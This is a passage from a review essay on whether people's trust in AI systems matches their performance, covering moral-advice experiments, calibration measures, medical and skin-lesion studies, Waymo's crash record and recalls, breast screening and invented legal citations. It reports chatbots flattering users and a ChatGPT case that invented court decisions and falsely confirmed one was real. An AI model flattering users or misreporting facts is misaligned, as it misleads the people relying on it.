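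| What participants saw | How often they preferred the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both replies, with labels | 46.8% |
| Both replies, without labels | 53.7% |

The label therefore reduced preference for the AI by about seven percentage points. This comparison is sound because both groups read the same replies and answered the same question. The much larger gap between 27.4% and 46.8% is harder to interpret because participants who saw only the dilemma said whether they would rather receive advice from a human expert or an AI, while the others said which reply was more useful. This difference probably explains some of the gap, but the gap still fits the idea that people object more to asking an AI for moral advice than to the advice itself.

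### What people say and what they do

The cross-cultural experiment reported in *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) was much larger than these, with 6,896 participants in 12 countries. Participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements about equally after advice from either. The difference in trust was greatest when the advice was utilitarian, meaning that it favoured the best overall result even if that required harming someone. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) had also reported an aversion to AI moral advisers, in four studies with 2,604 people. Wolff's dissertation at the University of Regensburg reports four more studies, in which advice from AI and from humans was about equally persuasive.

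The size of the cross-cultural experiment matters because small experiments cannot show that two effects are equal. In Landes and colleagues' experiment with the philosopher, the margin of error for the difference between the two advisers' influence was about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the advice. On that result alone, the philosopher could have been considerably more persuasive than ChatGPT. Several studies with the same result make such a difference less likely.

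A third experiment by Landes and colleagues suggests why people follow advisers they do not trust. The AI recommended the selfish option to 663 people and gave sensible reasons, absurd reasons (such as squirrels that tell fortunes) or none. A bare recommendation moved people about seven points towards selfishness, and sensible reasons did not make it detectably more persuasive. Absurd reasons moved people about seven points the other way. Adding reasons also made no difference in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), which used a dilemma about sacrificing one life to save five.

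Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and follow it if nothing looks wrong. They judge the answer more than the adviser. This protects them from obvious nonsense, such as talk of fortune-telling squirrels, but it would not help a patient using the mole program, because she would struggle to tell a wrong diagnosis from a right one.

The gap between attitude and behaviour is also a reason to measure both. Landes and colleagues might have wrongly concluded from ratings alone that absurd answers protect people from an adviser's later influence, or from changes in judgement alone that people did not mind the absurd answers.

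### Answers that suit the user

People also tend to trust a system more when they agree with its answers. Liu and Moore found in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* that people's trust in an AI's moral verdict, and their willingness to act on it, depended partly on whether the verdict fitted what they already believed. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people may also scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

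Self-interest has similar effects. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people had more trust in self-driving cars that protect passengers than in ones that protect pedestrians, and were less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they benefited from it. In another experiment, people behaved more dishonestly in a die-rolling task when they could delegate their decisions to an opaque algorithm. They may not have trusted the algorithm much, but it was useful because it let them cheat without quite deciding to.

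Landes and colleagues' results seem to point the other way, since participants rated the adviser as less trustworthy when it recommended the selfish option. But the participants were judging somebody else's laptop and had no money to gain. Selfish advice changed their judgements by an average of 22 points, compared with 15 for generous advice. This is weak evidence that they found selfishness tempting, because people in the third experiment started much nearer the generous end of the scale, and if the same was true here, selfish advice had more room to move them.

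Together with the experiments on flattery, this evidence suggests that high trust ratings sometimes measure how much people like a system's answers. A patient who hopes her mole is harmless may trust a program that classifies it as harmless, and the manufacturer would learn little about the program from her rating.

### Using the findings to gain undeserved trust

Experiments like these identify features that raise trust, and a company could use those features to sell a bad product. The maker of a mediocre program for checking moles could make it sound certain, add references that hardly support its verdicts and have it tell patients what they hope to hear. All of this would be cheaper than improving the program so that it finds more melanomas. Everett and colleagues warn that readers can easily take research on what increases trust as guidance for making systems more trusted, whether or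 not they are more trustworthy. Cheng and colleagues add that developers have little reason to reduce flattery, because it keeps people using their products, and that training models on users' ratings can make it worse.

The main reply is that the same findings help regulators and users recognise such features. For example, Naveed and Fain used a test that describes the same quarrel from each person's side and counts how often a model tells both people they are not in the wrong. A regulator could run this test before a chatbot went on sale, without recruiting participants. Cheng and colleagues offer their own measure of flattery for this purpose.

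The reply is convincing about regulators. Companies can learn what customers like from their ratings, so keeping the research secret would mostly leave outsiders ignorant. The reply is less convincing about users. If people describe a flattering chatbot as objective, knowing that some chatbots flatter may not help them recognise one that does. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might like flattery less once they can see it, but they did not test this.

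Some features that raise trust, such as accuracy, are good reasons to trust a system. A useful test of a feature is whether it would raise trust just as much in a worse system. A confident tone fails this test because a developer can add it to wrong answers as easily as to right ones, unless the system sounds confident only when it is likely to be right.

Labelling advice as coming from an AI can reduce people's trust in it even when the advice is good. Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could let people consider the arguments before learning which came from an AI, though they acknowledge that this raises difficult questions about manipulation. The delay is harmless in an experiment whose participants have agreed to it, but a company that did the same to its customers would be withholding something many of them care about. In nearly three quarters of the choices made before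 seeing any advice, participants chose a human expert. If Landes and colleagues are right that the label has little effect on whether people follow advice, the delay might not make the advice more persuasive, and the company would mainly gain customers who would not knowingly have asked an AI.

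## Experiments that compare people's trust with a system's performance

To find out whether flattery or confident wording makes people trust a system too much, researchers need to measure both how much people trust it and how often it is right. Comparing these measurements in one experiment addresses the empirical question of whether people trust the system and part of the normative question of whether it deserves trust.

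### Calibrated trust

The idea comes from research on automation in aircraft, ships and factories. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, started from cases where people trusted automation too much or too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty also failed to step in when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. But some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

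Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, an idea they credit to earlier work, including a 1987 paper by Muir. They also discuss resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose the mole program is right 95% of the time on sharp photographs and 60% on blurred ones. If a patient's trust drops only from 90 to 85 on a 100-point scale when her photograph is blurred, her trust has poor resolution.

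People who are inclined to trust do not necessarily trust too much. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4% of its failures, while the others noticed 18.7%. Research on trust between people has similarly found that highly trusting people are no more gullible than others and are better at predicting who will prove trustworthy.

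### Changing the system to see whether trust follows

A patient could have the right level of trust in the mole program by luck. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) therefore define warranted trust as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. They give the example of someone who trusts a program because it has a polished interface. Polished interfaces and accurate programs often go together, because companies with large budgets tend to produce both. But her trust is unwarranted, because she would keep trusting the program if its predictions got worse.

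This definition suggests a test:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for example by damaging it or by replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more people's trust changes when a system's performance changes, the more of that trust was warranted. Suppose experimenters reduce the mole program's accuracy from 90% to 60% without changing its interface. If average trust falls from 80 to 50, most of it was warranted, but if it falls only to 78, most of it came from something other than the program's accuracy.

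Jacovi and colleagues add that participants must have something at stake. People who already know the answer don't depend on the system, so asking whether they trust it measures nothing useful.

Warranted trust can still be at the wrong level. A user might rate her trust in a system at 95 out of 100 when it is right 80% of the time and at 75 when it is right 60% of the time. Her trust follows the system's accuracy but is always 15 points too high. Another user might rate every system at 80 and so be perfectly calibrated, by accident, for any system that is right 80% of the time. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) similarly notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted.

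A short experiment can also misclassify trust that rests on other people's checks. Suppose a patient trusts the mole program because of its CE mark. If researchers damage the program for an afternoon, the mark will stay in place and her trust won't change, so the test would count her trust as unwarranted. Yet a regulator might well withdraw the mark from a program that stayed bad, and Jacovi and colleagues themselves accept expert assessment as a source of warranted trust. To test this kind of trust, researchers would have to find out whether the regulator notices bad programs.

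### Subtracting one score from the other

Some engineers want a system to detect miscalibrated trust while people are using it. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot for trying this out. At each step it estimates the user's trust, H, and its own trustworthiness, M, both between 0 and 1, and calculates the gap:

gap = H − M

A gap above a threshold τ counts as overtrust, a gap below −τ as undertrust, and anything in between as calibrated trust. The researchers set τ at 0.08 for hiring tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.06 for legal tasks, so that the system would react sooner where mistakes were more serious.

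Fifteen people used the chatbot for a total of 144 steps while a hidden researcher inserted faults and corrections. When one participant began a legal task, their estimated trust was 0.658 and the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness was 0.925. The system recorded this gap of −0.267 as undertrust. A few steps later, estimated trust had risen to 0.876 and estimated trustworthiness had fallen to 0.730, so the gap was +0.146, or overtrust. The researcher then inserted a fault, which lowered the trustworthiness estimate to 0.492 and widened the gap to +0.384 before the participant had read the faulty answer. After they read it, their trust estimate fell to 0.650.

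The two numbers used in the subtraction are hard to obtain. The chatbot's first score came from a general knowledge test of the underlying language model, and it was so high that all 15 participants counted as undertrusting before they had asked anything. After that, the score depended on how serious the hidden researcher judged each fault to be. The scoring of the opening questionnaire also counted worries about privacy as a sign of greater trust.

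These choices affect the result that looks most practical. When the system recorded overtrust, correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all six cases, while adding an explanation narrowed it in one of four. But recording a correction automatically raised M. In three of the six cases the participant's trust also rose, so the gap narrowed without the participant becoming more cautious. Ding and colleagues present the study as a test of their design, not of users, and conclude that a single difference discards too much information about what produced each score.

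### Two users with the same average

Even with perfect estimates, a gap of zero between trust and performance can hide a serious problem. Suppose an AI system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and two people each decide which answers to accept.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (out of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (out of 20) | 16 | 4 |
| Answers accepted in total | 80 | 80 |
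| Share of right answers accepted | 80% | 95% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 80% | 20% |
| Net result if a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good | 0 | +60 |

Suppose users A and B each accept 80% of the answers from a system that is 80% accurate. Both look calibrated, but only B can mostly tell right answers from wrong ones. A is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one, which is no better than choosing at random.

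If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, A would do better to accept all the answers than 80% of them. Accepting 80% gives A a result of 64 − 16, or 48, while accepting all of them would have given 80 − 20, or 60. Someone who cannot tell good answers from bad ones should accept all of them if the system is above the break-even point and none if it is below.

Researchers therefore need two measures. For calibration, they can ask people how likely each answer is to be right, group the answers by the confidence people expressed, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share that was right. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by group size. For discrimination, they can calculate the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen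 wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who always tells the two apart. A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.875.

Neither calibration error nor AUC can replace the other. If a system is right 80% of the time, a person who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right has a calibration error of 0 but an AUC of only 0.5. A person who gives every right answer a 60% chance and every wrong answer a 50% chance has an AUC of 1 but a calibration error of 0.42.

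### What language models know and what people think they know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) applied both measures to 301 Americans. Each participant read a language model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions from a test of academic and professional knowledge, which most could not easily answer themselves. Others saw trivia questions.

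The researchers also extracted each model's own confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its answer, and did not show it to the participants. This let them compare how well people and models recognised the same mistakes:

| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (multiple choice) | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 (multiple choice) | 0.746 | 0.602 |
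| GPT-4o (trivia) | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People did only slightly better than chance. The models had information about which of their answers were doubtful, but their ordinary explanations did not convey it.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy, especially on the multiple-choice questions. This result is a little less damning because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of the chosen questions right. A participant with a fair idea of a model's usual accuracy would still have overestimated it here. The choice of questions does not explain participants' difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones in the same way, because there were plenty of both.

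In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the model sounded and how long its explanation was. Confident wording raised people's confidence in the answers, as in earlier experiments. Longer explanations also raised it but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and said how sure it was.

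Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model that sounds sure only when its internal confidence is high. From the judgements they had already collected, they kept only those in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Calibration and discrimination were both better in these judgements than with ordinary explanations. The result is promising, but the simulation cannot show how people would react after weeks of seeing a model match its words to its confidence.

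People got better at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones, but this did not help them answer the multiple-choice questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know the right one. When participants across these experiments replaced a model's answer with another, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. A patient who learns that the mole program is unsure about her mole is in a better position than these participants, as long as she can see a doctor.

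Honest wording can also only be as informative as the model's confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that on realistic factual questions, this confidence usually separates right from wrong answers with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85. A model that is wrong 25% of the time would therefore have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5%.

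### Trust in inaccurate medical advice

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which people judged answers to real medical questions. *NEJM AI* published the paper in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' replies from the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer the same questions. Four doctors rated the accuracy of the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low.

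In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with one reply to each, without knowing who had written it:

| | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People rated the low-accuracy answers only 0.2 points lower for trustworthiness than the high-accuracy ones, and about the same as the doctors' answers. In another experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each reply, and were right about half the time. They were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones.

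The study is good evidence that laypeople are poor at telling better medical answers from worse ones. The evidence that they overtrust the worse ones is weaker, because an answer would count as "low accuracy" even if one doctor called it accurate and the other three called it "maybe" accurate. The doctors who rated the answers also knew that an AI had written them, which may have made them harsher. When six other doctors rated answers by the AI and by doctors without knowing the source, their accuracy ratings showed no significant difference between the two, while doctors who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower.

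Participants may also have been right to trust the human doctors less. They found the doctors' replies harder to understand, and one reply, about taping fingers for American football, contained several typing errors. The participants also only imagined being the patient. By Jacovi and colleagues' standard, they had nothing at stake, so their answers may be a poor guide to what they would do with a real symptom.

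### Explanations, confidence displays and stated limitations

Developers often try to improve calibration by giving users more information. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Explanations can raise trust without reliably improving people's decisions. The accuracy people observe often affects their trust more than the accuracy a developer states. A more successful method was to make people commit to their own judgement before they saw the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this reduced overreliance, and it can also improve the decisions that people and AI reach together.

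Ventura and colleagues' own experiment, published in May 2026, used a real program very similar to the mole program. They showed 15 photographs of skin lesions to 418 people in Britain. Each photograph came with the program's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was, and those who best estimated the program's accuracy could earn a bonus.

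The researchers had first randomly assigned participants to one of five introductions. One group saw no example predictions. A second saw two confident predictions, a third saw two unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same.

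The group that received that warning trusted the predictions more than the group without examples (73 against 67 on a 100-point scale), although one might expect a warning to lower trust. The warning may have raised trust because people value candour. But the group that saw one example of each kind without the warning did not differ significantly from either of these groups, so the examples may have raised trust and the warning may have had little effect.

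In every group, average trust was close to the program's accuracy on the cases people had seen. Ventura and colleagues suspect that this was largely a coincidence, and the worked example supports their caution, since user A's average also matched the system's accuracy. They compared participants' average ratings with the program's overall performance, so their results do not show whether anyone could tell its good predictions from its bad ones.

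They also argue that participants noticed how good the predictions were, because the set of 15 cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their ratings were, but only 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves. This does not follow. If everybody rated every set at 70, they would be perfectly calibrated for a set on which the program was 70% accurate and off by 20 points for one on which it was 90% accurate. The set would then explain all of the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed how good the predictions were.

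Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, unsurprisingly, since the researchers did not tell participants the true diagnoses. Users of a real skin program would often not know the true diagnosis either, at least until a doctor had examined them.

The table compares the measures tested in these studies.

| Measure | Effect on the level of trust | Effect on telling right answers from wrong ones |
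|---|---|---|
| Longer explanations | Raised it | No improvement found |
| Sounding sure or unsure, whatever the model's confidence | Raised or lowered it | None to be expected, since the wording carries no information |
| Wording matched to the model's confidence | Brought it closer to the model's accuracy | Improved it, in a simulation |
| Examples with stated limitations | Raised it, compared with no examples | Not measured |
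| A standard warning to check the output (CRiDiT) | Left it unchanged in 21 of 26 cases of overtrust | Not measured |
| Committing to one's own judgement first | Reduced overreliance | Not measured directly, but joint decisions can improve |

The most promising measure, matching the wording to the model's confidence, gives users different information about different answers, which a general warning does not.

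### What a score for accuracy leaves out

Most of these experiments compare trust with accuracy, which is only part of what makes a system deserve trust. A patient might believe that the mole program is right 95% of the time and still rate her trust in it at only 60 out of 100, because its manufacturer sells her photographs. An experiment that compared her trust with the program's accuracy would record undertrust, although she was right about both the accuracy and the manufacturer. Lee and See already distinguished how well automation performs from how it works and what its designers intended it for, and trust can rest on any of these.

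Researchers could avoid the mistake by asking separate questions about accuracy and privacy, but participants may not distinguish between them. In Ventura and colleagues' experiment, ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. However, participants were rating single predictions, so they had little except accuracy to judge. They might distinguish between the questions better if they were choosing a program and had read its privacy policy.

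Many studies use reliance as a stand-in for trust, although people can rely on a system they do not trust. In CRiDiT, the system updated its estimate of a user's trust by giving about 85% of the weight to whether the user accepted or rejected an answer, and the rest to ratings.

Steyvers and colleagues' experiment shows that reliance can be a misleading measure of trust. Participants chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time, although the models were right only about half the time. Judged by reliance alone, participants badly overtrusted the models. But they knew too little to do better, and they did slightly worse when they departed from a model's answer, so following it was usually sensible even for someone who doubted it.

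Another difficulty is that trust, in the sense of willingness to depend on something, should vary with what is at stake. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 187 users of language models, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. After encountering hallucinations, 49% reported no change in their trust, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one. One user trusted the answers completely when a mistake would not matter, but only at 70% to 80% when they had to be right. This is reasonable as a description of when to depend on the model, but not as an estimate of its accuracy, which does not fall because a question is important. The survey did not measure how often the answers were right, so it cannot show whether these users' trust was calibrated. But the user's reply suggests that a trust score of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.7 may be different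 kinds of quantity, in which case the difference between them is hard to interpret.

### Is calibrated trust the right target?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue against making calibrated trust the general aim of research on AI-assisted decisions. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the path as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI adviser correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust was well calibrated, since the adviser's answer was right, but we learn little from that about whether she decided well.

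Their argument has three main steps. First, following an adviser is a form of delegation, and delegation is only one way of coping with uncertainty. The hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced. Second, researchers can measure calibration only if there is a correct answer to score against, the standard stays the same, and everyone already knows the options and the aims. Decision theorists call such problems "small-world". Third, many decisions for which people now use AI are "large-world", meaning that people do not know all the options or possible consequences and may still be working out what they want. To study calibration in these cases, experimenters first have to turn them into small-world problems, which removes what made them difficult. Benk and Sokol would prefer AI systems that also help people choose a strategy and work out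 their aims.

The hiker example doesn't support this argument very well. She trusted the adviser to find the shorter path, which it did, but then treated its answer as advice about which path was safer. Philosophers who analyse trust as "A trusts B to do X" can describe this mistake exactly, as can Jacovi and colleagues, who require researchers to state what a system is trusted to do. The example shows that experimenters can score the wrong task, but not that they were wrong to study trust.

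Benk and Sokol also go too far when they treat which path will lead to a head injury as an ill-specified or unanswerable question. An uncertain outcome does not by itself make a decision a large-world problem. Nobody can know the answer for one hiker in advance, but a rescue service could record how often people are hurt on each path in bad weather. An adviser that gave probabilities could then be right or wrong over many hikes, as a weather forecaster can.

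The argument is much stronger when the adviser can change what the user wants. Suppose a student asks a chatbot which career to choose, and it persuades her that income matters more than interesting work. It then recommends banking, and ten years later she is satisfied. The advice was good by her present standards but bad by her earlier ones. A researcher couldn't settle which standard to use by studying more cases, so there is no fixed score to compare with her trust in the chatbot.

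Their alternative also raises the problem of trust. If an AI system helps the student list her aims and options, she has to decide whether to trust the list. It might leave out a career that would have suited her, and she may have no way of noticing. Researchers could also test discrimination at this earlier stage of the decision, by asking career advisers what a good list would contain and then checking whether students notice omissions.

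Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and they do not claim that trust is irrelevant. Whether a mole is a melanoma is a well-defined problem, because a laboratory can examine the tissue. Whether a frail woman of 90 should have surgery for an early melanoma is a different kind of problem. Even with calibrated trust in the program's diagnosis, she would still have to decide what she wanted to do about it.

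## Deployed systems for which both questions have data

Most participants in the experiments described so far had little to lose, unlike passengers in a driverless car, women at a breast screening, or lawyers who sign a court filing. Records of real use also cover habits formed over months, and cases where an employer or a hospital chose the system. But no experimenter assigned these people to use AI, so the records rarely show why they use it. Evidence about a system's performance also seldom comes from the same people, places and dates as evidence about trust in it.

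### Waymo's safety record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes detailed figures on its crashes. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, whoever was at fault, which is 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

Waymo sells rides and chose how to make the comparison, so its choices deserve scrutiny. For example, it raised the human rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the finding of a large reduction does not depend on it.

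A more important limitation is that the comparison includes all human drivers, even those who are drunk or half asleep, so it does not show that a Waymo is safer than a careful, sober driver. Someone choosing between a Waymo and an Uber would want to know how often Uber drivers crash, but Waymo says nobody publishes the figures needed to calculate this.

The size of the reduction also depends on the injury rate of human drivers in each city. Waymo's own injury rates are fairly close, at 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human rates are 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so Waymo's reduction is 90% in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles.

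For crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, the reduction is 95%, based on about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Because there were so few crashes, the estimate could be off by chance, and the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%. Even the low end is a large effect.

The best reason to believe Waymo's figures is that outside researchers got similar ones. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by its publisher, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund. The institute's researchers examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of any kind that a person would typically report to the police. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for humans, but the sample there was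 small.

Even these researchers had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, because no rule requires companies to publish it. A company that overstated its mileage would look safer than it was. Other companies do not publish theirs, so nobody outside them can say how often their cars crash.

### The freeway ban and the recalls

Waymo's human benchmark covers only surface streets, but in November 2026 its cars had problems on freeways. On 5 November, three of them drove into an active construction zone near Burlingame, California. Another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it on 11 November. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city.

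Waymo also recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. At the end of the month, Waymo was still working on a fix and keeping the cars off freeways. A second recall, which followed a collision, concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. Waymo had completed the software update for this problem before it filed the recall.

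Waymo says the 11 freeway incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so none would appear in its injury figures. They would still matter to road workers, because they show that a system with a low crash rate can fail to recognise where a car must not go.

They also give passengers some reason to wait and see when Waymo says it has fixed a fault. Waymo had paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May, made corrections and gradually brought the rides back from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. A fix may also have failed with school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a federal inquiry into robotaxis that passed stopped school buses, mostly after Waymo had rolled out an update meant to prevent it.

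The evidence gives people good reason to rely on a Waymo for an ordinary trip on city streets, but much weaker reason to rely on one on freeways. Waymo says its crash comparison does not establish whether the cars are safe enough. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. He also pointed out that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, which means many of the recorded miles were driven by older versions.

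### Who is willing to ride

*5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. In the survey, 71% expected to feel little or no comfort as passengers in such a car, and 7% expected to feel extremely or very comfortable.

The 71% and Waymo's 82% are not comparable enough to show that the public undertrusts driverless cars. Pew asked about "a driverless car", which could belong to any company and drive on any road. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so someone who is uneasy about an unnamed company's car on a freeway may be judging the evidence quite well.

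A survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County comes closer. Waymo is the only driverless taxi service there, and the researchers collected answers between February and May 2026, near the end of the period that Waymo's figures cover. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* gives the share who considered each kind of transport "safe" or "very safe":

| | Safe from accidents or injuries | Safe from harassment or crime |
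|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | 9% | 23% |
| Uber or Lyft | 12% | 17% |
| Bus | 19% | 12% |
| Metro | 23% | 6% |

The four kinds of transport rank in exactly opposite orders in the two columns. A single question about trust in driverless taxis would have hidden this. Someone might take a driverless taxi because she fears harassment more than a crash. Women rated driverless taxis as safer from harassment than Uber or Lyft, by 21% to 13%, while men saw little difference.

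In the same city, Waymo's cars had 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The 9% therefore looks like undertrust, at least on surface streets. However, the gap between 9% and 12% could be due to chance, so residents may think that all taxis are about equally dangerous. Some may also have been thinking of other drivers, whom a Waymo cannot control.

In the Pew survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable with the idea, compared with 5% of everyone else. Most people who had ridden in one still did not describe themselves as very comfortable. As with the frequent AI users in the Melbourne survey, it is unclear whether the experience or the comfort came first.

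Trust also depends on what is at stake in a ride. J.D. Power found that 54% of consumers had high trust in self-driving vehicles for picking up food, but only 31% for transporting children. The car would be equally likely to crash on either trip, so these people seem to be reporting how much they would risk, like the language model user who trusted answers less when they had to be right.

Better safety records have not obviously increased public trust. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) describes yearly surveys of American drivers who knew something about automation. Their comfort with robotaxis declined over the period, while their trust in partial automation grew. Partially automated cars steer and brake, but a person has to watch the road constantly, and IIHS warns that many drivers trust these systems too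 much. American drivers may therefore be growing more trusting of automation that depends on their attention while becoming less comfortable with robotaxis, which have a good safety record without it.

These American surveys all ended before November, so they cannot show how people reacted to the freeway ban. The crash figures come only from American cities and have limited bearing on the unease about driverless cars that 73% of Britons reported in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*.

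### Breast screening

Evidence on performance is stronger in breast screening because researchers could randomly assign women to screening with or without AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January, reports the full results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. For half the women, two radiologists read every scan, as is usual in Sweden. For the other half, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

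Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Their rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026). False alarms were no more common with AI, and epocrates reports that screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

Some of the publicity overstated this result. ecancer describes AI support as reducing later diagnoses by 12%, but the rates imply about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse than two radiologists, and it did.

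The same rates imply that radiologists found roughly 340 cancers at screening with AI support and roughly 260 without it. The number of cancers that appeared later fell only slightly, so most of the improvement came from finding more at screening. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. However, ecancer reports that women in the AI group were less likely to be diagnosed with an aggressive or advanced cancer in the following two years.

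The trial is evidence that radiologists and AI together deserve trust. It does not show that the AI would do as well alone, because a radiologist read every scan. Women took part between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, so a hospital buying such software today may get a different version.

The trial also could not measure whether patients trusted the AI, because it was single-blinded and the women did not know which group they were in. In a study published in 2025, Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues surveyed 518 patients at a Texas medical centre. Fewer than 5% would accept AI reading their mammogram alone, while 71% wanted it as a second reader. These patients were American and were answering a hypothetical question, but most of them wanted something close to what the Swedish trial tested, so their caution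 seems well placed.

Radiologists' behaviour is more worrying, because wrong suggestions can mislead even the most experienced. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists in Germany classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

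Even experts, then, may accept an AI system's mistakes. The Swedish results suggest that this did little harm in practice, since neither false alarms nor missed cancers increased. The German experiment included far more wrong suggestions than a good system would make. If real errors are rare, radiologists who nearly always follow the AI can do well on average, but the few patients whose scans it misreads would suffer.

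### Invented citations in court

In legal work, the evidence of misplaced reliance on AI comes from court rulings. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing six court decisions that did not exist. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT answered yes. In June 2023 the judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000 jointly.

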